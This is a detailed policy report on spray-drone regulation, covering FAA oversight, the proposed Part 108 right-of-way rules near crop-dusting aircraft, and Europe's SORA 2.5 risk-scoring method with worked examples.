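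The standard limit for heavy spray drones is still three per pilot, and flying more requires a new petition. For drones under 55 pounds, the FAA can instead waive the Part 107 rule against one person flying several at once, as it did for one applicant in 2025. Since April 2026 it has also offered another kind of waiver under Section 927 of the 2024 Reauthorization Act. The FAA says this waiver adds to exemptions and does not replace them.

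The FAA's oversight has become lighter as the number of operators has grown. The agency studied Hylio's manuals and training programme closely and gave them as reasons for its decision. FAA's *Title 14 CFR Part 137 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Certification* (2026), a notice to inspectors that took effect in May, requires new operators to have manuals and produce them if the FAA asks, but not to submit them for review. FAA offices must normally inspect at least 20 per cent of their agricultural operators each year, but this requirement does not cover operators that fly only drones.

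A later operator can therefore get the same permission as Hylio without the scrutiny that justified it. An operator that copies a template manual and tests its own supervisor may be complying with every condition, and the FAA would not routinely find out how well its pilots cope with three drones. The notice also drops the medical certificate requirement for flights that the drone controls "autonomously", although the agency had objected two years earlier to Hylio's use of "fully autonomous".

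The FAA relies more on penalties than on advance checks. In February 2026 it updated its enforcement policy to focus on drone operators who break safety rules (NATA, *FAA Updates Enforcement Policy, Focusing on Non-Compliant UAS Operations*, 2026). Erickson said in September that a farm-drone company in the Pacific Northwest faced a fine of nearly $290,000 for alleged violations that include spreading fertiliser without an agricultural operator's certificate (Dorenkamp, *Ag drone boom brings increased oversight and potentially costly fines*, 2026). A fine that large should encourage other operators to complete their paperwork, but it is not evidence that one pilot can safely fly three drones.

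The FAA justifies the lighter regime by noting that it has approved hundreds of operators "with few incidents". It gives neither the number of incidents nor the hours flown, and doesn't separate fleets from single drones. The Depew injury, for instance, involved a single drone. The COA requires monthly reports of each drone's flights, hours, malfunctions and lost links. If operators have been submitting them, the FAA could publish a failure rate for heavy spray drones by dividing total malfunctions by total hours flown.

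## Sharing low airspace with crop-dusting aircraft: the proposed US Part 108 rule

Crop-dusting planes and spray drones work at nearly the same height, and a pilot flying at working speed can rarely see a drone in time to avoid it. Under the exemptions in the previous section, a drone must give way to every crewed aircraft. On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, that would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the remote pilot can't see the drone unaided. Over most farmland, the rule would also require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones.

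### Two kinds of aircraft at one height

A crop-dusting plane sprays from as little as 10 feet (3 m) above the ground, then climbs to turn at the end of each pass, sometimes to 1,000 feet (305 m). Mississippi State University analysed flight logs and found that the planes averaged 38 feet (12 m) across both passes and turns, according to NAAA's *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025). Hylio's drones spray at about 10 feet (3 m) and fly home at 20 to 40 feet (6 to 12 m).

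A farmer is unlikely to book drones and a crop-dusting plane for the same field at the same time, so most encounters will probably happen near a field boundary. These planes treat an average field of 166 acres (67 hectares), which takes about 38 passes if the field is square and each pass covers a strip 70 feet wide. On each turn, the plane flies a total of about 1,750 feet (533 m) outside the field, which can take it about 270 m over a neighbour's land and back. NAAA's mileage estimates imply about 29 million such turns a year over US cropland.

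Pilots can report hazards confidentially to a NASA-run system. In 2024 it received five reports of near misses or conflicts between crop-dusting planes and drones, all from July and August. In three of them, the drone was spraying an adjacent or nearby field. In another, the pilot swerved to avoid the drone and a wingtip struck the ground. For its Hylio decision in February 2024, the FAA had searched its accident data and found no near-collisions with farm drones.

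### How long a pilot has

A common working speed for these planes is 125 knots (64 m/s). The time before a head-on collision depends on how far away the pilot sees the drone:

| Sighting distance | Drone hovering | Drone approaching at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 3.1 s | 2.6 s |
| 400 m | 6.2 s | 5.1 s |
| 800 m | 12.4 s | 10.3 s |

In 2016 the FAA advised pilots that an average person takes 12.5 seconds to react, which includes recognising an object, realising that it is on a collision course and deciding what to do. To have that much time, the pilot must see a hovering drone from 804 m away. At that distance, a spray drone 3 m across looks as wide as a 24 mm coin seen from 6.4 m, and a camera drone 30 cm across looks as wide as the same coin seen from 64 m.

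The FAA replaced this advice in 2022 with a general call for vigilance, and a pilot who is already watching for wires may well react faster than average. But the drone is also hard to see because it is usually below the horizon, against the crop. An object on a collision course also stays at the same place in the windscreen, so it has no sideways movement to catch the pilot's eye. NAAA cites a model from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in which a pilot at 125 knots has less than a 10 per cent chance of spotting a large drone in time, and almost no chance of spotting a small one. These figures were calculated, not measured in test flights, but they agree with the arithmetic above.

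### What the survey of near misses can show

The survey figures in the first section, a rise from 11 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2025, come from NAAA (2026). They are shares of operators (businesses), not pilots. The 2024 survey counted an operator if the owner or any of the company's pilots had had an unsafe encounter. NAAA's membership figures give an average of 2.3 pilots per operator, so the share of pilots affected in 2025 could be as low as 9 per cent.

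Few operators answered. NAAA (2025) gives completion rates for what appears to be the same survey, with the 2025 figure taken about three weeks before it closed. If the survey went to all 1,560 crewed operators that the association represents, the numbers would be roughly these:

| Year | Completion rate | Replies | Share with an unsafe encounter | Operators with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17.9% | 279 | 11% | 31 |
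| 2024 | 19.6% | 306 | 16% | 49 |
| 2025 | 13.5% (still open) | 211 | 20% | 42 |

On these estimates, chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise since 2023 (95 per cent range about 2 to 15 percentage points). It could explain the rise from 2024 to 2025, when the number of affected operators may have fallen.

Self-reports can overstate or understate the share of operators who encounter drones. Operators who have had a frightening encounter are more likely to fill in the form, and if none of those who ignored it had an encounter, the true share for 2025 would be under 3 per cent. But pilots can report only the drones they see, and they may miss many that pass close by.

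### What the FAA proposed

The FAA had not published the final rule by 3 December 2026. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 requires the agency to issue it within 16 months of publishing the proposal, by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House office that reviews federal regulations has had the final text since 10 July. The terms below come from the proposal and may differ in the final rule.

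Part 108 would cover drones flying at or below 400 feet (122 m), whether or not anyone can see them. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operator would get approval for an area by specifying its boundaries, take-off and loading sites, and approximate number of flights a day. The operator would also need adequate radio coverage and a procedure to follow if it loses contact with a drone.

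Approval would come as either a permit or a certificate. The limits for farm work below come from DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), and most of the other details from NAAA's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025):

| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Active drones | Up to 10 | More than 10 |
| Weight of each, with load | Up to 1,320 lb (599 kg) | No limit in the section on farm work |
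| Population density | Category 1 only | Higher categories possible |
| Valid for | 24 months | No expiry date |
| Safety management system | Not required | Required |
| Training programme | Not part of the application | Part of the application |

NAAA thinks the missing weight limit is an oversight, because another part of the proposal caps all Part 108 drones at 1,320 pounds, eight times the weight of Hylio's AG-230.

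The limit of ten applies to an operator's fleet and would not let one person fly ten drones at once. The FAA would still judge requests to fly several drones together case by case, so the proposed rule doesn't settle how many drones one person can safely supervise.

The density categories run from 1 (remote or unpopulated land) to 5 (the centres of large cities). Agri-Pulse's *FAA proposal aims to streamline drone certifications* reports a concern that these limits could frustrate farm operators. An empty field on the edge of a town might fall outside Category 1 because of nearby houses, and its owner would then need a certificate to spray it.

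Two roles would replace the certificated remote pilot. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, including staff training. A flight coordinator would oversee the drones in flight and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA certificate. Staff could work at most 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, which may be tight in the spraying season.

The FAA considers permit holders' operations less complex, so it doesn't ask them to submit a training programme. It expects most operators to hold permits, so most wouldn't have to submit one. NAAA objects that permit holders are the small businesses that need oversight most, since a handful of people would fill all the roles. In a family firm, the supervisor could be deciding whether their own spouse is a competent flight coordinator.

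**Aircraft.** Manufacturers would test their drones against FAA-accepted industry standards and declare that the drones comply. This is less demanding than certifying a crewed aircraft, but it would be a new requirement for spray drones, because their present exemptions waive the airworthiness certificate. Since manufacturers would test their own products, the value of a declaration would depend on how demanding the standards are and how often the FAA checks compliance.

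A drone would also have to be made in the United States or in a country whose airworthiness agreement with the United States covers drones. Without such an agreement with China, the rule would exclude the drones that DJI and XAG build there.

Automated data service providers could keep drones apart from each other and from crewed aircraft, and an operator could act as its own provider. A shared service adds a common-cause failure, since one outage could leave every fleet in a district without traffic information at once. Operators would have to report such failures to the FAA.

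**Spraying rules.** Farm drones under Part 108 would no longer be subject to the agricultural rules in Part 137. Part 108 has similar provisions, including a ban on releasing chemicals in a way that endangers people on the ground. NAAA asks how an operator who can't see the field would know that someone had walked into it. A separate US Environmental Protection Agency rule requires the operator to stop spraying when anyone comes within 100 feet (30 m). The Part 108 proposal doesn't require equipment for detecting people, and the SESAME trials show there is little evidence that such equipment works well enough.

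**Reports.** Operators would report each drone's total flight hours, along with unplanned landings, losses of control or radio contact, and any damage above $500.

### Detect and avoid, step by step

When the remote pilot can't see the drone or the sky around it, equipment has to do the looking. With a crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position, detect and avoid works like this:

1. The aircraft finds its position by satellite and broadcasts it about once a second, together with its height and velocity. The general name for this is electronic conspicuity. ADS-B Out is the main standard, and the proposal would also accept simpler transmitters, which can be portable.
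2. A receiver on the drone, at the ground station or at a data service picks up the signal.
3. Software calculates when the two aircraft will be closest, and how close, if both keep to their present course.
4. It compares that distance with a safe minimum.
5. If the distance is too small, the drone stops, moves aside, descends or lands. The proposal would forbid it to pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft except at a safe distance.
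6. Once the aircraft has gone, the drone resumes its work.

The usual formula for the third step is:

**t = −(r · v) / (v · v)**

Here r is the plane's position relative to the drone, v is its relative velocity, and the dots stand for multiplying matching components and adding the results. Suppose the drone is hovering and the plane is 2,000 m ahead of it and 60 m to one side, flying straight at 64 m/s. Then t is 2,000 × 64 / 64², or about 31 seconds, and the plane will pass 60 m from the drone.

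The drone needs enough warning to get out of the plane's way. Suppose a drone at 40 feet waits one second for the next broadcast, then its software takes two seconds to confirm the track and two more to start the manoeuvre. Landing takes another four seconds. In those nine seconds the plane covers 580 m. Over flat, open land the signal carries much further than that, but a hill or a thick belt of trees can block it at this height. If the first signal arrives when the plane is 500 m away, the drone is still in the air when the plane reaches it.

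A camera drone at 400 feet may be safer staying there than landing, unless the plane is about to pull up into a turn. Descending at 3 m/s takes about 41 seconds and brings the drone into the heights where the plane is working.

Crop-dusting planes also change course far more often than the formula assumes. A plane in the next field heads straight for the drone on about 19 of its 38 passes and turns at the boundary each time. Software that projects a straight path would land the drone 19 times, and the crew would be tempted to make the software less sensitive. Keeping the drone on the ground until the plane has finished is simpler. At the average distances above, the plane needs about 15 minutes for the field, not counting refills, so the drone loses roughly one battery's worth of flying.

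The broadcast position can also be wrong. Under the proposal, positions from the simpler transmitters would have to be guaranteed only to within half a nautical mile (926 m). Satellite positions are usually accurate to a few metres, but software that had to rely on the guaranteed figure would need to allow for the plane being up to 926 m closer than its broadcast position, a distance it flies in 14 seconds. NAAA adds that on larger crop-dusting planes, even a well-placed portable transmitter has a much weaker signal towards the nose, and so towards a drone straight ahead.

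To detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position, a drone needs its own sensors, such as radar, cameras or microphones, and software that can tell a distant plane from a bird. The proposal would require this ability only in Class B and C airspace, the controlled zones around busy airports, and over Category 5 areas. Drones flying over farmland would not need it.

A pilot's own ADS-B receiver would not help to find the drone either. Under the proposal, drones would not transmit ADS-B data, according to a crewed-aviation group's analysis quoted in General Aviation News (2025). They would have to carry lights and broadcast Remote ID, a separate identification signal.

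### Who would give way

FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that reopened the proposal for comment, summarises the general rule and its exceptions. The last row of this table comes from the proposed text on "shielded areas", which NAAA reproduces:

| Situation | Who gives way |
|---|---|
| The crewed aircraft broadcasts its position | The drone |
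| It is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport | The drone |
| It is in Class B or C airspace or over a Category 5 area | The drone |
| It is anywhere else and doesn't broadcast | The crewed aircraft |
| The drone is in a shielded area, such as within 50 feet (15 m) of a power line | The crewed aircraft if it doesn't broadcast; unclear if it does |

The fourth row matters most to crop-dusting pilots. About 10 per cent of the crop-dusting fleet had ADS-B Out when NAAA surveyed operators in 2019. The share may well have risen since, but any pilot without it would have to avoid drones that are very hard to see.

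### The case for the proposal

Supporters, including the drone industry association AUVSI, argue that case-by-case permission can't keep up with demand. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* describes the present system as a patchwork that allows new uses but limits their growth.

Supporters of making right of way depend on broadcasting argue that a drone can reliably avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position, and can do so from a long way off. Detecting an aircraft that doesn't broadcast takes sensors that some commenters told the FAA are prohibitively expensive and unproven. Aviation Week's *New Proposed Drone Rules Enhance Airspace Safety*, which defends an advisory committee's earlier version of the proposal, adds that the FAA already requires ADS-B in most controlled airspace. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but rejected this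 because of the cost. The right-of-way rule would instead give pilots a reason to buy a transmitter without forcing them to.

The advisory committee also argued that drones will save lives in the long run by taking over dangerous low-level flying. It called the risk of collisions in the meantime "short-term" and "minimal". Drones could save lives, because crop dusting kills pilots every year and a drone that hits a wire has nobody on board.

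NAAA replies that the risk won't be short-term, because drones are nowhere near replacing planes. It argues that even eighty drones with 10-gallon tanks can't match one plane with an 800-gallon tank, since they fly more slowly and have to refill far more often. As a trade body for crewed operators, NAAA has an interest in saying so, but the acreage supports it. Planes treat about 127 million acres of US cropland a year, nearly eight times the area drones treated in 2025, so the two will share airspace for many seasons.

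### The case against it

Crewed operators object most strongly to the evidence behind the proposal. The advisory committee used air traffic radar and ADS-B records to judge how often crewed aircraft fly low. Radar doesn't work well below 500 feet, and with only about a tenth of the crop-dusting fleet transmitting, the ADS-B records could have missed the rest. The committee's finding that low airspace is mostly empty may therefore be largely a result of gaps in its data.

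The committee's charter named crop spraying as one of its subjects, but NAAA says that nobody from the crop-dusting industry was invited. Jim McClay, director of airspace at the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, complains that the committee's leadership came solely from the drone industry. Even if drone companies know the technology best, that doesn't explain the absence of crop-dusters, who could have corrected the committee's picture of low-level flying.

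AOPA (2025) asks that all BVLOS drones have some form of detect and avoid, on board or on the ground, and that right of way depend on which aircraft can manoeuvre better. A hovering drone can usually move aside more easily than a loaded plane. Groups representing crop-dusters, aerial firefighters and helicopter pilots took a joint position with AOPA. McClay said that pilots accept their duty to look out and want drone operators to accept "a shared responsibility" (AOPA).

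The right-of-way rule matters less for safety than either side suggests, because an aircraft can give way only to what its pilot or equipment has detected. If a plane has no transmitter and a drone has no sensors, neither can avoid the other, and the rule only determines who is to blame after a collision.

Fitting crop-dusting planes with transmitters is one way to prevent collisions with drones. Based on an average of two aircraft per company, there are about 3,100 planes to equip, compared with more than 5,500 registered spray drones, according to NAAA's *Issue Brief* (2026). Each transmitter also alerts every nearby drone equipped to receive its signal. This is probably the cheaper remedy overall, but operators of crewed aircraft would pay for it while drone operators gained much of the benefit.

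Sensors on drones would still be worth having as a second safeguard, because a transmitter can fail or be switched off. NAAA calls the cheaper kind of transmitter promising, but wants drones everywhere to be able to detect aircraft that aren't transmitting. It has also adopted a policy of advising its pilots to circle a field before they descend to spray it. Circling takes little effort, lets the pilot look for drones from above, and gives the drone crew time to hear the plane.

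### The problem with power lines

The National Agricultural Aviation Association's "highest concern" is the shielded areas, where the FAA expects no crewed aircraft. They include the space within 50 feet of power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines. With permission from the infrastructure's owner, a drone in these areas would not have to give way to crewed aircraft, even those broadcasting their positions.

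A University of North Dakota study for ASSURE, the FAA's research alliance, found that crop-dusting planes regularly fly within 25 feet of power lines as they enter and leave fields. In the study, average flight paths passed 3 to 6 feet from the lines on the way out and 10 to 15 feet on the way in. Pilots have to fly near the lines because they treat crops right up to the edge of the field. The FAA, however, described crop-dusting planes near structures such as power lines as a "remote possibility".

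The proposal also contradicts itself. The section for drones removes their duty to give way in a shielded area, but the revised rules for crewed aircraft give right of way to any aircraft that broadcasts its position. If a plane with ADS-B meets an inspection drone beside a power line, the pilot and the drone's operator may each expect the other to give way.

NAAA describes a plane that climbs from 15 feet to clear wires and meets a drone flying 30 feet above them. If the pilot begins the climb 200 m from the wires, the plane reaches them in about three seconds. Levelling off would take the plane into the wires, and pulling up harder could stall a loaded aircraft.

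The permission requirement gives little protection here, because an electricity company has no particular reason to know which fields along its lines farmers are having sprayed on a given morning. If the FAA keeps the shielded areas, it could require drone operators to contact neighbouring farms before a flight, or limit shielded flights to places and seasons without crop dusting. Most spray drones would not benefit from these areas, and the main users are likely to be companies that inspect power lines and pipelines.

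### The reopened comments and the audits

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. Many commenters warned that different rules in different places would confuse pilots. Others supported wider use of transmitters, and some thought the only workable answer was to require them on all low-flying crewed aircraft. A smaller group thought drone operators should bear more of the cost.

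On 28 January 2026 the FAA reopened the proposal for comment for another 14 days. It asked which alternatives to ADS-B Out already exist, how soon manufacturers could supply them in the United States, what standard they should meet, and whether they can keep the aircraft anonymous. It also asked whether an indicator that warns the pilot when the device has stopped working would have any drawbacks. Such an indicator would be important because, under the proposed rule, a pilot whose transmitter fails would lose right of way without knowing it.

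These questions suggest that the FAA was looking for a cheap transmitter it could recommend or require. It did not ask about shielded areas, and it said it would not consider comments on other subjects in this round, although earlier comments would still count. *FAA Transitions* (Jones, 2026), a presentation by the owner of a spray-drone business, reports that about 800 more comments arrived.

Two government watchdogs have questioned parts of the FAA's preparation. In June 2025, the transport department's inspector general found that separate FAA offices held different parts of the drone data and did not routinely share them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft, as Ryan reports.

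According to the inspector general's findings, as recounted by NAAA, only four of 50 internal requests for drone data between February 2021 and May 2024 were for the team writing the BVLOS rule. In one, the team asked how many miles inspection companies had flown out of sight and whether they had met crewed aircraft. The office could supply the number of flights and hours, but it did not collect data on how often a visual observer spotted a crewed aircraft and the drone operator had to respond. With that number, the FAA could have estimated how often drones and crewed aircraft meet, which neither side in the right-of-way dispute has measured.

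Jones, who supports the change, expects one to two years of "highest risk and confusion" while operators adopt the new rule, and thinks many will stay under the old exemptions for as long as they can. If the final rule keeps the proposed right-of-way terms, the pilot of a plane without a transmitter could meet two identical spray drones, only one of which has to give way, and be unable to tell which.

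## Scoring the risk before permission: Europe's SORA method, with China and Japan

In Europe, most operators who want to spray by drone must complete a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) before they apply for permission. The method combines the risks on the ground and in the air into a level from I to VI, and higher levels require stronger evidence.

### The version in force

EASA now applies SORA 2.5, which its *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) introduced following JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024). EASA published the decision on 29 September 2025 and it took effect immediately, according to Traficom's *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology* (2026). The steps and tables below come from EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which is labelled Amendment 3. EASA's *Corrigendum to Decision 2025/018/R* (2025)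 later renumbered the change as Amendment 4.

Version 2.0 is still in use because EASA did not repeal the decision behind it. Norway accepted new applications under 2.0 until 31 March 2026 and grants authorisations for two years, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025). Some operators there can therefore fly under the old scoring until 2028.

### Who can skip the full method

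EU law puts drone flights into three categories. The "open" category needs no permission, but it forbids dropping material, which rules out spraying. The "certified" category is for the most dangerous flights, such as carrying passengers. Spraying normally falls into the "specific" category in between, where an operator can avoid the full SORA in two ways:

- **A standard scenario** is an operation that regulators have already assessed. The operator declares that it will follow the conditions and needs no individual authorisation. The drone must carry a class label, and the labels for these scenarios are only for drones under 25 kg and 3 m across, so large sprayers don't qualify.
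- **A predefined risk assessment (PDRA)** still requires an application, but EASA has done the scoring. PDRA-S01 suits farm work with drones of up to 25 kg over ground that the operator controls. PDRA-G03 covers low flights over thinly populated land and limits size and impact energy instead of weight, so a heavy sprayer may qualify if it is no more than 3 m across.

An operation that doesn't meet these conditions needs the full assessment. Permission to fly is separate from permission to spray, which depends on pesticide law (see the next section).

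### Scoring the ground

This example uses a spray drone that measures exactly 3 m across and weighs 80 kg with a full tank. It can fly at up to 15 m/s but sprays at 7 m/s, about 3 m above the crop. The field is a 16-hectare (40-acre) square, and the pilot keeps the drone in sight.

The ground score depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below. This is the part of EASA's table that matters for farm drones:

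| People per km² | Drone up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None except people taking part (controlled ground) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Each extra point means roughly ten times the risk. The table doesn't include weight, so the drone gets the same score whether its tank is full or empty.

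The area to score is larger than the field, because a drone may overshoot the edge or fall beyond it. EASA provides formulas for two margins. The first is the contingency volume, the space in which the pilot can still bring a straying drone back:

- 7 m for errors in satellite position, position holding and the map
- 7 m for one second of reaction time at 7 m/s
- 2.5 m to stop, from v² / 2g with the drone tilted back at 45 degrees

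That makes 16.5 m. The second margin is the ground risk buffer, where a drone that has left the contingency volume should come down. The simplest rule makes it as wide as the contingency volume is high, plus half the drone's width. EASA considers a planned flying height of less than three drone widths unrealistic, so the calculation starts at 9 m, although the drone sprays at 3 m. Allowances for an upward overshoot raise the height to 17.4 m, and adding half the drone's width makes the buffer 18.9 m wide.

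The two margins add about 35 m on every side, so spraying 16 hectares requires about 22 hectares. Under the Hylio exemption, a field of the same size needs about 48 hectares clear of outsiders.

The stopping distance may be too short for a sprayer. The 45-degree formula assumes that the motors can lift at least twice the drone's weight. In the Japanese tests after the Kokonoe accident, the drone braked at only about 3 m/s², and at that rate it would need more than 8 m to stop from 7 m/s.

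**Controlled ground.** If the operator can ensure that nobody from outside enters the 22 hectares, the ground score is 1. The operator is fully responsible for this, and the authority may ask how it will keep people out.

**Land with a footpath.** Now suppose a public path runs along one side of the field. The operator must use the highest population density in the area, on a map with squares of 200 m by 200 m. If one walker is in a square at any given time, the density is 25 people per km², which gives a score of 4.

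An official map might not show those walkers, because EASA defines population density as the number of people living in an area. EASA acknowledges that maps based on census data often show recreational land as empty, and it lets authorities add corrected values. If an authority hasn't done this, an operator relying on the map could give the path a score of 3 instead of 4.

The operator could also avoid the problem by not spraying within 35 m of the path. This would leave about 1.4 hectares untreated, or 9 per cent of the field.

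### Subtracting for safeguards

The operator can lower the score with any of four safeguards, but not all of them suit a sprayer:

| Safeguard | Points off | Use on this farm |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter: most people nearby are indoors | 1 or 2 | None, because walkers in a field have no roof |
| Restricted times or places | 1 or 2 | Spraying at dawn, with evidence that at least 90% fewer people are about |
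| Watching the ground and steering away from people | 1 | Practical when the crew can see the whole area |
| A softer or smaller impact, for example with a parachute | 1 or 2 | Very little, because a fall from 3 m takes 0.8 seconds |

Watching the ground is the easiest option. The crew must be able to see most of the area under the drone, and the pilot must change the route to avoid people. The operator writes down the procedure and declares that it works. Watching the ground lowers the footpath case's score from 4 to 3.

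A whole point is generous for a safeguard that nobody has to measure. Under EASA's formula for visual range, a 3 m drone still counts as in sight when it is 1,000 m from the pilot. At that distance, the pilot may see the drone but miss a child behind a hedge. If the operator relies on a camera instead, it must detect people reliably, and the SESAME trials offer little evidence that detection software can do this over crops.

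### Scoring the air

The air score runs from ARC-a, where meeting a crewed aircraft is very unlikely, to ARC-d, which includes busy airspace near airports. Uncontrolled airspace below 500 feet over the countryside is normally ARC-b.

A farmer could argue for ARC-a, which includes very low flights where crewed aircraft don't normally go. EASA gives the example of flights planned to stay below 30 m. A drone spraying at 3 m would fit, unless crop-dusting planes or helicopters work nearby. In the United States, crop-dusting planes fly at an average height of 12 m, so a low ceiling alone would not justify ARC-a there. The authority has to agree that the local airspace qualifies.

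Keeping the drone in sight can lower the air score by one class, but never to ARC-a. It is also an acceptable way to avoid collisions in any class if the operator documents how the crew will spot other aircraft and decide when to move away.

If the pilot relies on observers instead, their warning must arrive within 15 seconds. A crop-dusting plane at 64 m/s covers 960 m in that time. EASA assumes an observer can't detect traffic more than about 3.7 km away, which leaves less than a minute in total to warn the pilot and avoid the plane.

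### Reading off the level

The ground and air scores together give the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL):

| Air score | Ground score 1 or 2 | Ground score 3 | Ground score 4 | Ground score 5 | Ground score 6 | Ground score 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

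An operation with a score above 7 belongs in the certified category. For the farm, the results are:

| Situation | Final ground score | SAIL in ARC-b | SAIL in ARC-a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground | 1 | II | I |
| Footpath, no safeguard | 4 | III | III |
| Footpath, crew watching the ground | 3 | II | II |

In ordinary rural airspace, closing the footpath and watching it both lead to SAIL II, although controlled ground is plainly safer for walkers. The air risk keeps the controlled field from dropping to SAIL I.

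### When 60 centimetres changes the result

For a multi-rotor drone, EASA measures size diagonally, between the tips of opposite propellers. Suppose a four-rotor sprayer has its motors at the corners of a square, 2.2 m apart on the diagonal, with propellers 1.4 m long. It is just under 3 m wide from side to side, but its official size is 3.6 m.

That puts it in the 8 m column. The footpath now scores 5, which means SAIL IV, or SAIL III if the crew watches the ground. SAIL IV would require a drone whose design EASA has verified, and few farm operators could arrange that verification themselves.

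The operator can contest the choice of column by calculating the critical area, the ground on which a crash could hit someone. The 3 m column allows up to 65 m². With 30 cm added on each side for the width of a person, this drone sweeps a strip 4.2 m wide, so the strip would have to be more than 15 m long to exceed that area. A sprayer that loses power at a height of 3 m while moving at 7 m/s travels about 5.5 m before it hits the ground, so the operator has a good case for the lower score.

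In replies to comments on its guidelines, EASA explains that the critical area is a property of the drone and doesn't depend on the SAIL. A manufacturer could therefore calculate it once for all its customers.

### Staying inside the area

Containment addresses the risk that the drone flies beyond the buffer. The operator looks at the surrounding land out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, or 5 km if that is farther. This drone would fly 2.7 km in that time, so the operator uses 5 km.

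The calculation uses the average density here, because a runaway drone could go in any direction. For a 3 m drone at SAIL II, with no credit for shelter and no crowd of 40,000 or more within 1 km, the requirement is low if the average is below 500 people per km² and medium if it is between 500 and 5,000.

The surrounding area is about 87 km². A town of 50,000 people within it raises the average population density to about 575 people per km², even if the rest is empty farmland. The requirement then rises from low to medium. At SAIL III it would stay low, because the operator must already have shown that the drone is less likely to get out of control.

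| Containment | What the drone must achieve | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No probable single failure takes it out of the planned volume, or it leaves less than once per 1,000 flight hours | A declaration, backed by a design review and a test of ending the flight |
| Medium | The same, and no single failure takes it beyond the ground risk buffer | Supporting evidence, such as tests or analysis |
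| High | It leaves the planned volume less than once per 10,000 flight hours, or no remote single failure takes it out, and the medium buffer rule applies | A report from EASA verifying the design |

At every level, the flight must end immediately if the drone leaves the planned volume. A geofence that only displays a warning would not be enough unless the pilot also had a procedure for bringing the drone down.

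### What the operator has to prove

The SAIL sets the required strength of evidence for 17 safety objectives. At SAIL II, six need no proof, ten need low robustness and one needs medium. At SAIL III, only one needs no proof, six need low robustness, nine need medium and one needs high. Robustness combines a measure's integrity with its assurance (see the first section), and its rating is the lower of the two.

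| Objective | SAIL II | SAIL III |
|---|---|---|
| Competent operator | Checklists, training and maintenance procedures in a manual | An audit by the authority or its delegate before the first operation |
| Reliable design | Normally nothing to show | A hazard assessment and a statement of compliance from the designer |
| Maintenance | Written instructions, authorised staff and a log | A scheduled programme that meets a recognised standard |
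| Flight and emergency procedures | Tests or simulations by the operator | The same, validated by the authority or its delegate |
| Recovery from human error | Nothing to show | Low robustness |
| Design for bad weather | Nothing to show | Medium robustness |

For flights within the pilot's sight up to SAIL II, the authority may also grant permission after checking only the compliance matrix, a form listing where the operator keeps each piece of evidence. The operator must still have the evidence ready for inspection. EASA (2025) presents the lighter paperwork for most in-sight flights as one of the main simplifications in SORA 2.5.

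If the crew at the farm with a footpath promises to watch the ground, the operator may therefore get permission just by completing a form. Otherwise, the operator needs an audit, a statement from the manufacturer and procedures that the authority has validated.

### How safe is SAIL II?

EASA says the SAIL is not a quantity, but it links some levels to failure rates. At SAIL IV, the drone should go out of control less than once per 10,000 flight hours. EASA's example for SAIL III implies a limit of once per 1,000 hours. If the pattern continues, SAIL II would allow one loss of control per 100 hours.

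A sprayer that flies 200 hours a year could crash twice in that time and still be within the limit, which is a lot for a farm. The low population keeps the risk to outsiders down, but the benchmark excludes the crew, who are beside the drone at every battery change.

The harm-per-hour formula from the first section gives a rough check. With one loss of control per 100 hours, a critical area of 65 m² and 5 people per km², it gives about 3 deaths per million flight hours, compared with EASA's target of fewer than one. To meet the target, the actual critical area would have to be under 20 m². That is plausible for a 3 m sprayer that drops almost straight down, but a drone that skids along the ground has less safety margin than its score suggests.

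Operators can also earn a higher level through experience. In one of EASA's examples, an operator with a SAIL II authorisation flies 3,000 hours without losing control and may then fly over land with ten times the population density, as long as nothing else important changes. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a failure support a failure rate of at most one per 1,000 hours, which matches the implied limit for SAIL III. Hylio reported the same number of hours to the FAA, but under EASA's approach it would also have to show that it never lost control during those hours.

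### Ten drones, the same score

None of the scoring steps depends on the number of drones. Ten sprayers over a field get the same ground score as one, because the target is a rate per flight hour. But at one loss of control per 100 flight hours, a crew flying ten drones would see one every ten working hours.

EASA deals with fleets mainly in its definitions and scope. It distinguishes drones that fly relative to one another, as in a light show, from drones that fly independently under common management. For the first kind, it recommends that the operator examine common-cause failures and adapt the method with the authority's help. Three sprayers working separate strips may share a ground station and a position signal, but they are probably the second kind, which the recommendation doesn't cover.

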